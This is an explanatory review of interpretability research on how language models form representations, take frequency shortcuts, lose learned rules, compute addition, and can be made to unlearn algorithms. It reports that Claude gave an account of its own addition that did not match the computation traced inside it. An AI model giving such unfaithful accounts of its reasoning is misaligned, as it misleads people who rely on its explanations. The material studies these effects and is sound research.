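*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model of text in which hidden concepts determine the next token. It shows that the next-token objective and the way gradient descent searches for a solution together favour linear representations of those concepts, and it confirms some of the theory's predictions in Llama 2. The theory explains why models might represent concepts linearly, but not why some concepts become easier to read than others.

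*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* considers a network with too little room to preserve everything. In the simplest case, the priority of a combination of input features is how often it matters multiplied by how much it helps prediction when it does. Suppose one combination matters at 1% of positions and lowers −log p there by 2, while another matters at 10% of positions and lowers it by 0.1. The average reductions over all positions are 0.02 and 0.01, so a network with room for only one should keep the rarer combination.

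If this is right, co-occurrence counts are only a rough guide, because two names may often appear together without either helping to predict the other, and those co-occurrences would do little to produce a map. Outside the simplest case, the theory predicts which group of directions the network preserves, but no single direction in that group has to match a named concept.

### Which is larger, France or Brazil?

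To answer "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?", a model should retrieve both areas and pick the greater, but it could also guess. Chan, Huang and colleagues studied how models move from guessing to comparing during training in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026).

France has an area of about 552,000 km² and Brazil about 8.5 million km². But the corpus used for the OLMo-2 models mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. A model that picks the more familiar name will therefore answer "France", and so will a model that always picks the first country in the question. Asking the question in both orders separates the strategies:

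| Strategy | Answer for "France and Brazil" | Answer for "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the more frequent name | France | France |
| Pick the first name | France | Brazil |
| Pick the last name | Brazil | France |
| Pick the larger area | Brazil | Brazil |

One pair is not enough, since a model might answer "France" both times because it has the areas wrong. The researchers therefore fitted a regression to the model's answers on many pairs:

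P(model picks country 1) = σ(a + f · log(count₁/count₂) + v · log(area₁/area₂))

The function σ converts any number to a probability. A large f means the answers follow frequency, a large v means they follow area, and a represents a preference for the name listed first or last. For France and Brazil, in base-10 logarithms, the frequency term is about 0.50, which favours France, and the area term is about −1.19, which favours Brazil. At each checkpoint, the researchers removed one term at a time and measured how much worse the regression predicted the model's answers.

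Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model that has learned nothing about area can still do better than chance by guessing that the country mentioned more often is larger.

#### Changing the amount of task data

Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch, on about a billion tokens of text per pass. At this size, the models didn't learn to compare countries by area from natural text alone, so the team mixed in synthetic sentences that name two countries and correctly say which is larger. These sentences demonstrate the comparison without giving the areas.

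| Share of synthetic sentences | Tokens of them per pass | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.01% | about 100,000 | Frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.1% | about 1 million | Frequency, briefly position, then area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | about 10 million | Frequency, then area within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was almost identical in all four conditions, peaking at step 200 of 7,560 and fading by step 1,000. The models never learned the comparison when the added sentences made up 0.01% of the corpus, but they did at 0.1%. Unlike Merullo's threshold, this result comes from deliberately changing the training data. Natural text makes up at least 99% of the corpus in every condition, so the added sentences are very likely the cause.

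To check whether a model had simply memorised the answer for every pair, the researchers left 20% of the pairs (4,644) out of the synthetic data and tested a model on those. Its answers came to depend on area about as strongly as they did for pairs it had seen. The model had therefore learnt something it could apply to new pairs, though perhaps not the areas themselves. Each country still appeared in many other comparisons, and a model could learn a ranking by size from these. The regression describes only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the model used such a ranking or compared two stored numbers.

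#### Making all countries equally common

In natural text, a few countries get most of the mentions. In one of Chan's training mixtures, the most common country appeared 6,800 times as often as the rarest. The researchers built other mixtures that spread mentions much more evenly across countries, and in the most even one this ratio fell to 11. They kept the share of synthetic sentences at 0.1%.

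When frequencies were even in both the natural and the synthetic text, the frequency phase nearly disappeared, and the models learnt to compare areas sooner and more strongly. Comparisons of national income gave a similar result. For people's years of birth, the synthetic sentences mattered more. The early frequency phase was strong when some names were much more common than others in those sentences, and weaker when the names were equally common. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because people appear less often than countries in natural text.

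A model needs enough text to learn a comparison, but when some names are much more common than others, it can take the shortcut of picking the more common name, which delays learning. A trace of this shortcut remained late in training, when models trained on uneven frequencies were still more accurate on pairs where the more common name was the right answer.

The experiment changed the data, but less cleanly than the one that varied the amount of synthetic text. Evening out the counts required choosing different documents, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge also changes the topics. For example, a corpus with fewer mentions of the United States contains less American politics. Some of the effect could come from these changes in topic.

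#### The same phases in larger models

OLMo-2 models trained on natural text, without synthetic sentences, went through similar phases. Chan and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints each of models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. When the models compared countries by area, the answers of all four first tracked frequency, then position. The 1B and 7B models' answers continued to track position, while the 13B model's began to track area after about a trillion tokens and the 32B model's after about 400 billion. By the end of this stage of training, the 1B model was right 61% of the time and the 32B model 84.5%.

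The researchers extended the test of the 32B model to nine comparisons, including films by box-office takings and universities by age, and asked for the smaller item as well as the larger. At the earliest checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of the answers in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The more common name is usually wrong in those versions, so partial knowledge of the facts can't easily explain the result. Later, the model sometimes relied heavily on the order of the names. After 84 billion tokens, when asked which of two people was born more recently, it picked the second name in both orders for 72.5% of pairs.

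The phases also occur in these larger models, but nobody changed the models' training data, so the results don't show that uneven frequencies cause the phases there. They do show that frequency in the corpus is not the only requirement, because all four sizes trained on trillions of tokens and only the two largest learnt to compare countries. By contrast, a linear map for a common relation could form even in a 1B model.

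### Rules that a model learns and then loses

A model can lose a rule even after seeing enough examples to learn it. Li and Sreedhar (2026) describe such a case in *Natural Ungrokking*. ("Grokking" is when a network learns to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples.) They trained a small transformer, with 11.5 million parameters, on web text and tested whether it matched pronouns to names. After "Sue cried because", for example, the model should give "she" a higher probability than "he". In one run, it did so for 94% of test items by step 925, but its score was close to zero by step 3,500.

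The model still completed "Tom cried because" correctly, and the change was not visible in its overall loss. Sentences in which "she" follows a girl's name continued to appear in the training data. A more common pattern seems to have displaced the rule. In this web text, "he" is more common than "she", so a general preference for "he" gives the right prediction more often than not, and this preference grew stronger as training continued.

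To track this competition, Li and Sreedhar measured log p(she) − log p(he) after girls' names, which is positive when the rule prevails and negative when the general preference does. In the two runs where the measure was reliable, it fell below zero within 100 steps of the drop in accuracy. The model's activations at the point where it predicts the pronoun also carried less and less information about the gender of the name, until a simple classifier could barely beat chance. The model had lost a working internal representation even though the text that supported it was still in the training data.

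#### Editing the evidence

The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories where many more examples support it, and in none of the runs on web text. But the two corpora differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that frequency is the cause. The researchers therefore edited TinyStories and trained new models on it. When they changed every "she" that followed a girl's name to "he", the rule failed in all three runs, and the average preference switched from strongly favoring "she" to strongly favoring "he".

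They repeated the experiment with "a" and "an". The original corpus has 485,862 cases of "an" before a word that starts with a vowel and 20,731 cases of "a" in the same position, a ratio of 23.4 to 1. Changing half the correct cases to "a" leaves 242,931 correct cases and 263,662 incorrect ones, a ratio of 0.92 to 1.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Correct cases per incorrect case | Final accuracy |
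|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy on three unrelated grammatical rules hardly changed. The rest of the corpus stayed the same, so the edits caused the decline. Unsurprisingly, a model trained on mostly wrong examples learns the wrong rule, but the experiment also shows that the loss is gradual and largely confined to the rule whose examples were edited.

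Restoring a rule was much harder. Li and Sreedhar added sentences that support the pronoun rule to the web corpus, at up to three times their density in TinyStories, but the rule did not return in any run. When they also tried putting all the extra sentences before the point where the rule usually collapsed, one model scored 100% while training on them but lost the rule after they stopped.

The added sentences deliberately used different names from the test, so a model could have learnt that "she" follows the added names without generalising this to "Sue". The result therefore doesn't prove that a lost rule can never return.

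#### How a rule could vanish without any deletions

Li and Sreedhar warn that filtering a corpus could keep a model from learning a rare rule without removing any examples of it. On their account, learning the rule depends on how often its evidence appears relative to the rest of the text. Suppose a corpus of 1 billion tokens contains 200,000 examples of a rule, and a developer adds 3 billion tokens of text that has none. All 200,000 examples remain, but their frequency falls from 1 in 5,000 tokens to 1 in 20,000. If the new text also contains a competing pattern, the model may learn that pattern instead.

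This is an inference, because the researchers didn't test it by diluting a corpus. Their edits turned supporting examples into counterexamples, which is a harsher change than dilution. In the mildest pronoun edit, "she" and "he" became about equally common after girls' names, and the rule didn't collapse in any of the three runs. They also failed to predict how rare a rule has to be before a model loses it. Their counting method missed many examples in the web text, and both of their advance predictions about how rules would rank by support were wrong.

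Larger models may be less likely to lose a rule they have learned. In the public Pythia checkpoints, the same pronoun rule appeared early in models of every size tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It later collapsed in the smallest models, most severely in the 70M model, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more. Li and Sreedhar only observed finished training runs at this scale and did not edit the data. A large model might still lose much rarer rules.

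## Addition as described and as computed

Schools teach addition as a procedure that works through the columns from right to left. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds the ones (6 + 9 = 15), writes 5, carries the 1 and adds the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which gives 95. If a and b are the two digits in a column and c is the carry from the column to its right, then

r = a + b + c

digit to write = r mod 10

carry to pass on = 1 if r is at least 10, otherwise 0

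The carry is the only information that passes from one column to the next, so researchers can look for it inside a network. If a model adds this way, its activations should represent a carry of 1 after it adds the 6 and the 9, and changing that 1 to 0 should change the answer from 95 to 85.

Web text contains both descriptions of carrying digits and examples of addition, such as the totals in price lists. A model can predict the sums in these examples with any method that gives the correct numbers.

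### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic dating from October 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a "replacement model" that approximates the feed-forward layers with 30 million *features*, units that are rarely active and often have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how strongly each feature contributed to other features and to the answer.

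To see what a feature does in addition, they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In such a plot, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for numbers that end in 6 and 9 appears as a regular grid of points. For 36 + 59, the graph contained two paths that ran in parallel:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the two numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
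| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The paths combine at the output. Of the nearby numbers ending in 5, 95 fits best because it is only 3 away from the rough estimate of 92, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. The estimate's error doesn't change the answer, because the true sum is the closest number with the right last digit whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from it.

This also explains how a model can add without carrying. In the school method, 6 + 9 gives a 5 to write and a 1 to carry. In Claude, the feature for "6 + 9" supplies the 5, and the rough path already accounts for the tens. But Claude, like most pupils, has memorised the table of one-digit sums.

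### How Claude explained its answer

The researchers also asked Claude for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. Claude said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as before in both the rough path and the last-digit path.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Claude learnt each ability. It learnt to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learnt to add because training strengthened whatever circuits made the right number more probable. Next-token prediction doesn't force the explanation to match the method. Learning how people add helps a model predict their explanations of sums, regardless of how the model itself adds.

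Claude therefore recalled a method that gives 95 and described it correctly, but the description is not evidence of how Claude itself computed the sum.

### Addition in citations and tables

If Claude had only memorised strings such as "36+59=95", the feature for 6 + 9 would be active only on written sums. Lindsey and colleagues looked through text on which it was active and found it in several places where the numbers to add were not written next to each other:

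- In a table of astronomical measurements, one period started at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and Claude predicted an end at minute 45.
- In a business table, the costs in one column rose by a constant amount from row to row.
- In a list of references, an article had appeared in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995, the year of publication.

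In the reference list example, the number 1959 doesn't appear in the text, so Claude had to supply it from memory. When researchers replaced Claude's feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature determines the last digit.

A model can also use the result of a sum as an intermediate step. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed Claude towards answering 9, but other features, which indicate that a multiplication follows, led to circuits that used the 9 to reach 27. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a related kind of reuse in Llama, which applies ordinary base-10 addition to concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as months.

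"6 + 9" fits the definition of a concept as a distinct, reusable unit. It recurs across contexts, and changing it changes the output. How Claude recognises that a reference list calls for addition remains unexplained.

Attribution graphs gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes. The replacement model reproduces Claude imperfectly and takes its attention patterns as given, so the graphs don't explain how Claude selects which numbers to combine. The study shows that these mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how often Claude uses them. Claude's weights and training data aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the work or look for the training text that produced the features.

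### Numbers as positions on a circle

The last-digit path needs a representation in which 6, 36 and 1,996 have something in common. Wrapping the number line around a circle provides one. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T land on the same point. The point's coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), are *Fourier features* of the number. To add two numbers, a network can add their angles:

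| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | The sum is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | The sum ends in 5 |

The circles with periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. For example, an odd number divisible by 5 must end in 5. A position on a circle doesn't record how many full turns were made, so this method discards the carry. A network can represent rough size with a circle whose period is larger than any number it handles.

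Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this scheme in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. They then read off the model's top prediction at each layer. In layers 20 to 30 it was rarely right but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers corrected it.

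They then removed either the long periods or the short ones from the outputs of the attention heads, the feed-forward networks or both. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal:

| Removed | From attention | From feed-forward | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors were the kinds the scheme predicts. Without long periods in the feed-forward networks, answers had the right last digit but were off by 10, 50 or 100. Without short periods in attention, answers had the wrong last digit but were off by less than 6.

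Models without the extra training on sums behaved similarly. GPT-J and Phi-2, prompted with four examples, showed the same periods in their activations, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations are not public, every error was a multiple of 10. Such errors could result from computing the last digit correctly but the approximate size incorrectly, or from omitting a carry.

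### What pretraining contributes

Zhou and colleagues also provided the first evidence that these features come from pretraining. Every token has an *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network. In GPT-2-XL and other pretrained models, the embeddings of numbers vary strongly with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When the researchers trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on only sums, these periods did not appear. Accuracy reached only 94.4%, and many answers were off by one.

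The result was clearer with GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters. Trained from scratch on sums, it reached 53.95% accuracy. Training was then repeated with random weights everywhere except in the embeddings, which were copied from the pretrained model and kept fixed. Accuracy rose to 100% in all five runs. Everything else about the training was the same, so the improvement came from the embeddings.

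However, a pretrained embedding contains information besides remainders, and the researchers did not test the periodic part by itself. The experiment also does not show what in the pretraining corpus shaped the embeddings, which could have been lessons on arithmetic, worked sums or text that happens to contain numbers.

### Which properties of the text matter

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, addressed this by retraining models on altered text. It corrects an inference that readers could draw from the earlier paper. Strong periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear in every language model tested and even in older word embeddings. They also appear in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the corpus. Round numbers are presumably more common than their neighbours, which gives the list a period of 10. A strong period in the embeddings may therefore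 show only that the model has learned how common each number is.

A period of ten can be strong even when the last digit can't be read. As a simplified example, suppose a model places every number on a line, at a position equal to its last digit plus B times its tens digit. If B is 0.01, then 3, 13 and 23 sit at 3, 3.01 and 3.02, and the last digit is easy to read. If B is 1, then 13 sits at the same position as 4, so the last digit can't be read from the position. But in both cases, numbers ending in 4 are on average one unit further along than numbers ending in 3, so the period of ten is equally strong.

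Fu and colleagues therefore used linear probes to test whether the remainders could be read from the embeddings, scoring chance as 0 and perfect accuracy as 100. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text and altered the text in one way at a time:

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77 |
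| At most one number in each sequence | 45 |
| Split into windows of two tokens | 41 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another passage | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | About 0 |

The strong periods remained in every condition, but the remainders were readable only when numbers appeared in meaningful contexts. Some of this information came from the surrounding words and some from other numbers nearby.

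The model trained on text with one number per sequence never saw a sum in digits, since "6 + 9 = 15" contains three numbers. It still reached a score of 45, which corresponds to identifying the last digit about half the time. Much of the representation that exact addition uses can therefore arise from text that neither explains nor demonstrates addition. The representation also helps a model learn to add. When the researchers later trained models on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, the one that had seen unaltered text learnt much faster than the one that had seen random numbers.

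Besides the text, the architecture and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights during training) affected the score. Trained on the same data, two newer recurrent designs scored nearly as high as the transformer. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed at chance until the researchers added connections that let information skip layers. The transformer scored 85 with an optimizer called Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2, one of the recurrent designs, scored 77 with Muon and 80 with AdamW.

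The tokenizer's influence was clearest in models trained only on addition. The tokenizer in these experiments gives every number up to 999 a single token and splits longer numbers into groups of up to three digits. In a nine-digit sum, each group of the answer is therefore

(group from the first number + group from the second + carry) mod 1000

Because the total wraps around at 1,000, learning remainders helps with the task, and all the models learnt them almost perfectly. Models trained on sums that stay below 1,000, where each number is one token and nothing wraps around, stayed near chance on remainders, and their representations varied with the optimizer and the random starting point.

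The number base also affects which remainders a model learns. Models trained on base-15 addition learnt remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance; 16 is not a product of smaller numbers that share no divisor other than 1.

### Number frequency and rough size

How often numbers appear may also affect the rough path. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds that models space numbers roughly logarithmically, so 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200, and much farther apart than 100 and 110.

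Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, compared this spacing with the training data in 2026. They counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four documented corpora and fitted the curve

count(N) ∝ N^α

If α is −1, the number 100 appears ten times as often as 1,000, and if α is −2, a hundred times as often. Among nine models trained on these corpora, those whose corpora contained relatively more large numbers had less compressed number lines, and models with less compressed number lines were better at telling which of two numbers is larger.

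The result is a correlation, and it has little statistical weight because it comes from nine models trained on four corpora. Corpora with more large numbers might also contain more code or financial data, which could affect the number line in other ways. Nobody in this work changed the counts and retrained a model, as Chan and colleagues did for countries.

*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) examined 26 numbers in three models and found that more common numbers have more variable representations, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, possibly because they appear in more kinds of context. If a model represents the size of some numbers less precisely, its rough path should make more errors when adding them, but these studies measured representations and comparisons, not sums.

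### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a rival account in which models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an overall method. They studied Llama 3, GPT-J and Pythia on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". By patching activations, they located the parts of Llama 3 8B that account for 96% of its performance on arithmetic. Within these parts, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for high accuracy.

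Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range slightly more probable. Others respond to even numbers, to a particular remainder after division, or to a first number within some range. For 226 − 68, more of these neurons raise the probability of 158 than of any other number, and no single neuron determines the answer. A program sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types.

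To check that the rules matter, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. Switching off neurons chosen for a particular sum lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of others. When the model got a sum wrong, it had at least as many relevant rules as usual, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

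The rules also developed gradually. In Pythia, the researchers examined checkpoints from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000, and found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. At each checkpoint, rules that survived to the end of training accounted for, on average, 79% of the rules' total contribution.

Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of this mechanism and object that Zhou and colleagues studied a model with extra training on sums. The objection has limited force because GPT-J and Phi-2 showed the same periods without that training. The accounts also overlap. A neuron that responds to even results is a Fourier feature with period 2, and one that responds to results from 150 to 180 contributes to a rough estimate. Claude's two paths could each consist of many such neurons. The accounts disagree mainly about whether the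 rules form larger parts with distinct jobs or simply add up.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found evidence that Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which read a three-digit number as a single token, use separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. To test this, they ran the model on one sum and copied in a group's activity from another. For example, copying the ones group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed as expected for 51% of sums with the ones group, 33% with the tens group and 68.5% with the hundreds group.

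Many neurons in these groups also follow rules of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues describe. For example, a neuron for even results belonged to the ones group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. The rules may therefore be parts of a more orderly mechanism. However, about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in each layer belong to one of the groups, so copying a whole group is an imprecise intervention.

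### The search for a carry

A model that computes each digit separately still has to account for carries. Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the ones group passes a carry to the tens. They again started from 347 + 231 = 578 but copied in the ones group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the group passed on the carry, the answer would be 582. The probability of 572 rose much more, so the group supplied the 2 but not the carry. A model using the school method would need to represent the carry somewhere else.

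Other researchers searched for the carry directly with *distributed alignment search*. This method learns new axes for a model's activations, so that swapping the values along some of them between two runs has the same effect as swapping a chosen variable, here the carry. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, included the carry in two-digit addition as a test case. The results were at chance in Gemma 2 and showed only faint signs of success in Llama 3.1. *MIB* acknowledges that these models may have no carry variable.

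Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports the most thorough search in a model whose training is public. Dalton tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two, four and six digits, using the checkpoint from the end of each stage of post-training: training on examples of good answers (SFT), training on preferences between answers (DPO) and reinforcement learning (the final checkpoint).

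Dalton first trained linear probes for the carry into each column. At the end of the prompt, the probes were right 71.1% of the time in the SFT checkpoint and 73.8% in the final one, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common value. As in the road problem, the probes might have worked out part of the answer from the input, in this case the digits. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written steps, they were right only 57.2% and 60.8% of the time.

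Dalton then tried to change the carry in three ways. Suppose the model is working out 1327 + 5148 = 6475 in writing. The ones digits, 7 and 8, leave a 5 and send a carry into the tens. In a matching problem, the ones digits might be 2 and 3, which also leave a 5 but send no carry. If the swap between the two problems moves only the carry, the model should write 6465, with only the tens digit changed.

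Dalton tried to steer the model by pushing its activations along the probe's direction, as far as the average for the opposite carry. This made the predicted answer no more probable than equally large pushes in random directions did.

Dalton trained distributed alignment search on 1,024 pairs of problems, used 256 more to choose the best version, and tested it on 64 new pairs. It produced the predicted answer for one test pair (1.6%) in the SFT checkpoint and eight (12.5%) in the final one. The swap replaced about half of the 4,096 dimensions, and in the SFT checkpoint it left the other digits intact in only 62.5% of cases.

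In an activation patching experiment, Dalton copied the activations of the eight tokens just before the column's calculation, at layer 27 of 32, after trying various layers and lengths of text on a small development set. On 64 pairs outside that set, the patch never produced the predicted answer. The other digits stayed the same in 92.2% of cases, so the patch did not fail by disrupting the rest of the calculation.

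#### What the failed swaps leave open

The model may have no carry variable, if it adds by combining the sum's rough size with its last digit or by adding up many small rules. Or it may have one that these methods missed. The carry could be spread over more tokens or layers than Dalton replaced at once, or stored in a form that a linear method can't isolate. When the steps are written out, the text before the column often states the carry, so the model can still get it from tokens that the swap didn't change.

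The alignment search succeeded in only 3.1% and 9.4% of cases even on the problems used to choose its best version, so poor transfer to new problems doesn't explain its failure. Either the layers and positions it tried held no carry of the form it was meant to find, or its training didn't find it. The rise from one success to eight is also poor evidence that post-training created a carry, since patching showed no such difference between the checkpoints.

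A successful swap would not have settled the question either. Standard alignment search can't align the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but when Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave the search slightly more freedom in *Parasite Features*, it could swap the carry successfully. For example, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 would change the answer from 91 to 81.

But closer inspection showed that the search had combined two unrelated directions. One separates sums with a carry from sums without. Moving along the other, which is at right angles to the first, raises or lowers the answer by ten. Ordinary sums differ only along the first direction, so in normal use the carry information found there does not change the answer. Removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers could also use the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than ten,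 which no method of addition calls for. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small loss of accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use the two directions.

The transformer design allows exact addition. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) trained 46 small transformers from scratch on long sums and found, using interventions, that they compute exact carries. They work out which columns produce a carry and combine this information from left to right, whereas pupils work from right to left. Their training data contained no description of addition, but it included many extra sums with long chains of carries, on which approximate methods fail. Ordinary text probably contains few such sums, which may be why pretrained models do not need an exact method.

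### Carrying in writing

When Olmo writes out its steps, it often adds column by column, as taught in school, and states the carries. Dalton tested whether these written steps help produce the answer.

Among the problems for which a checkpoint finished its response both ways, writing out the steps changed accuracy as follows:

| Checkpoint | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.1% | 84.1% |
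| DPO | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Final | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the final checkpoint's gain was statistically significant, and it was not significantly larger than the SFT checkpoint's gain. The final model also failed to finish many of the longer problems, which the table leaves out.

Dalton got a clearer result by exchanging written steps between checkpoints. On 100 problems, each checkpoint was given complete steps written by either the SFT or the final model and continued from there to the answer. Replacing the SFT model's steps with the final model's raised the SFT checkpoint's accuracy from 89% to 96% and the final checkpoint's from 91% to 95%. These gains are similar, so post-training seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use them.

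Wrong steps could also mislead the models. On ten of these problems, both checkpoints answered correctly without steps, but the SFT model's written steps led to a wrong answer. Given those steps, the SFT checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final checkpoint seven times. The models therefore rely on the written steps even when they could answer correctly without them.

To test whether the carries in particular matter, Dalton blocked the model's attention to chosen parts of the text. Blocking only the line that uses a carry did about as little damage as blocking a random line, probably because the line before it usually states the carry too. Blocking both lines changed the final checkpoint's digit in that column more often than blocking a random pair of lines, but for the SFT checkpoint the difference was within the margin of error. Blocking both lines also disturbed other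 digits and sometimes prevented the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't explain the whole effect.

With the text held fixed, blocking lines about carries changed the predictions of the DPO and final checkpoints more than those of the SFT checkpoint. But writing did not make the DPO checkpoint more accurate, so a checkpoint can depend on written carries without using them well. The differences between checkpoints were smaller for borrowing in subtraction. Each stage of post-training used different data, so these comparisons can't show whether reinforcement learning itself caused the changes.

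Two further results fit poorly with the idea that Olmo simply runs the school method internally. The school method produces the last digit first, but when Dalton asked for the last digit first, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 22.7% in the SFT checkpoint and from 85.9% to 56.9% in the final one. Part of this drop may come from the unfamiliar format, and the two digit orders were tested on different problems. Olmo was also most accurate, at 96.8% to 100%, on sums in which a carry runs through every column, even though they require the most carrying. Some of these sums may be easy for other reasons. For example, 9999 + 1 appears in the post-training data.

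On this evidence, language models use the described method when they write out their working, and the final Olmo checkpoint depends to some degree on the carries it writes. Nobody has shown that a pretrained model also uses the method internally. The written method still relies on internal computation, because a line such as "3 + 5 + 1 = 9" doesn't explain how the model got the 9. A memorised table of the kind found in Claude would be enough for sums that small, and the text can hold the carry.

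## Twenty textbook algorithms with their names or content suppressed

Olmo can write out the school method of addition, but it has probably read many descriptions of that method and may only be repeating them. The cleanest test of whether a model can work out a procedure for itself would use a model that had never read about it, but retraining a large model without one algorithm is expensive. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead trained existing models to stop recalling an algorithm and then gave them a programming problem that calls for it.

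The researchers chose 20 algorithms and three open-weight models: Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which have 4 billion parameters each, and Google's Gemma-4-12B. They ran unlearning separately for each pair of algorithm and model, producing 60 altered models, each meant to lack one algorithm and keep the other 19.

### Training a model to stop recalling an algorithm

The unlearning objective adds two losses:

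L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

Here λ is 1. The second loss comes from ordinary training on about 20,000 mathematics and programming examples, so that the model keeps its other abilities. The first comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each of 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, and another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judges them. An answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is readable and reveals nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. The training then compares each reward with the others in the group:

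A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers earn a reward, the mean is 0.25 and A is about 1.7 for those four and −0.6 for the other twelve. Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable.

When all 16 answers fail, A is zero for each and the model learns nothing. This usually happened at first, so the researchers began with about 3,000 examples of a model not knowing the algorithm. To make each example, they replaced the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recorded the original model's answer, and put the real name back.

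Some questions name the algorithm and ask about it. Others describe a problem, such as finding a shortest path, and ask for a method. The researchers made each answer start with words like "Okay, I remember it", because otherwise the model might have learnt only to open with a refusal.

Under the judge's instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm, an answer fails if it contains the name, a common misspelling of it, or the name of the related A* algorithm. It also fails if it correctly states the core steps without naming the algorithm, even when the model presents them as "a fresh derivation".

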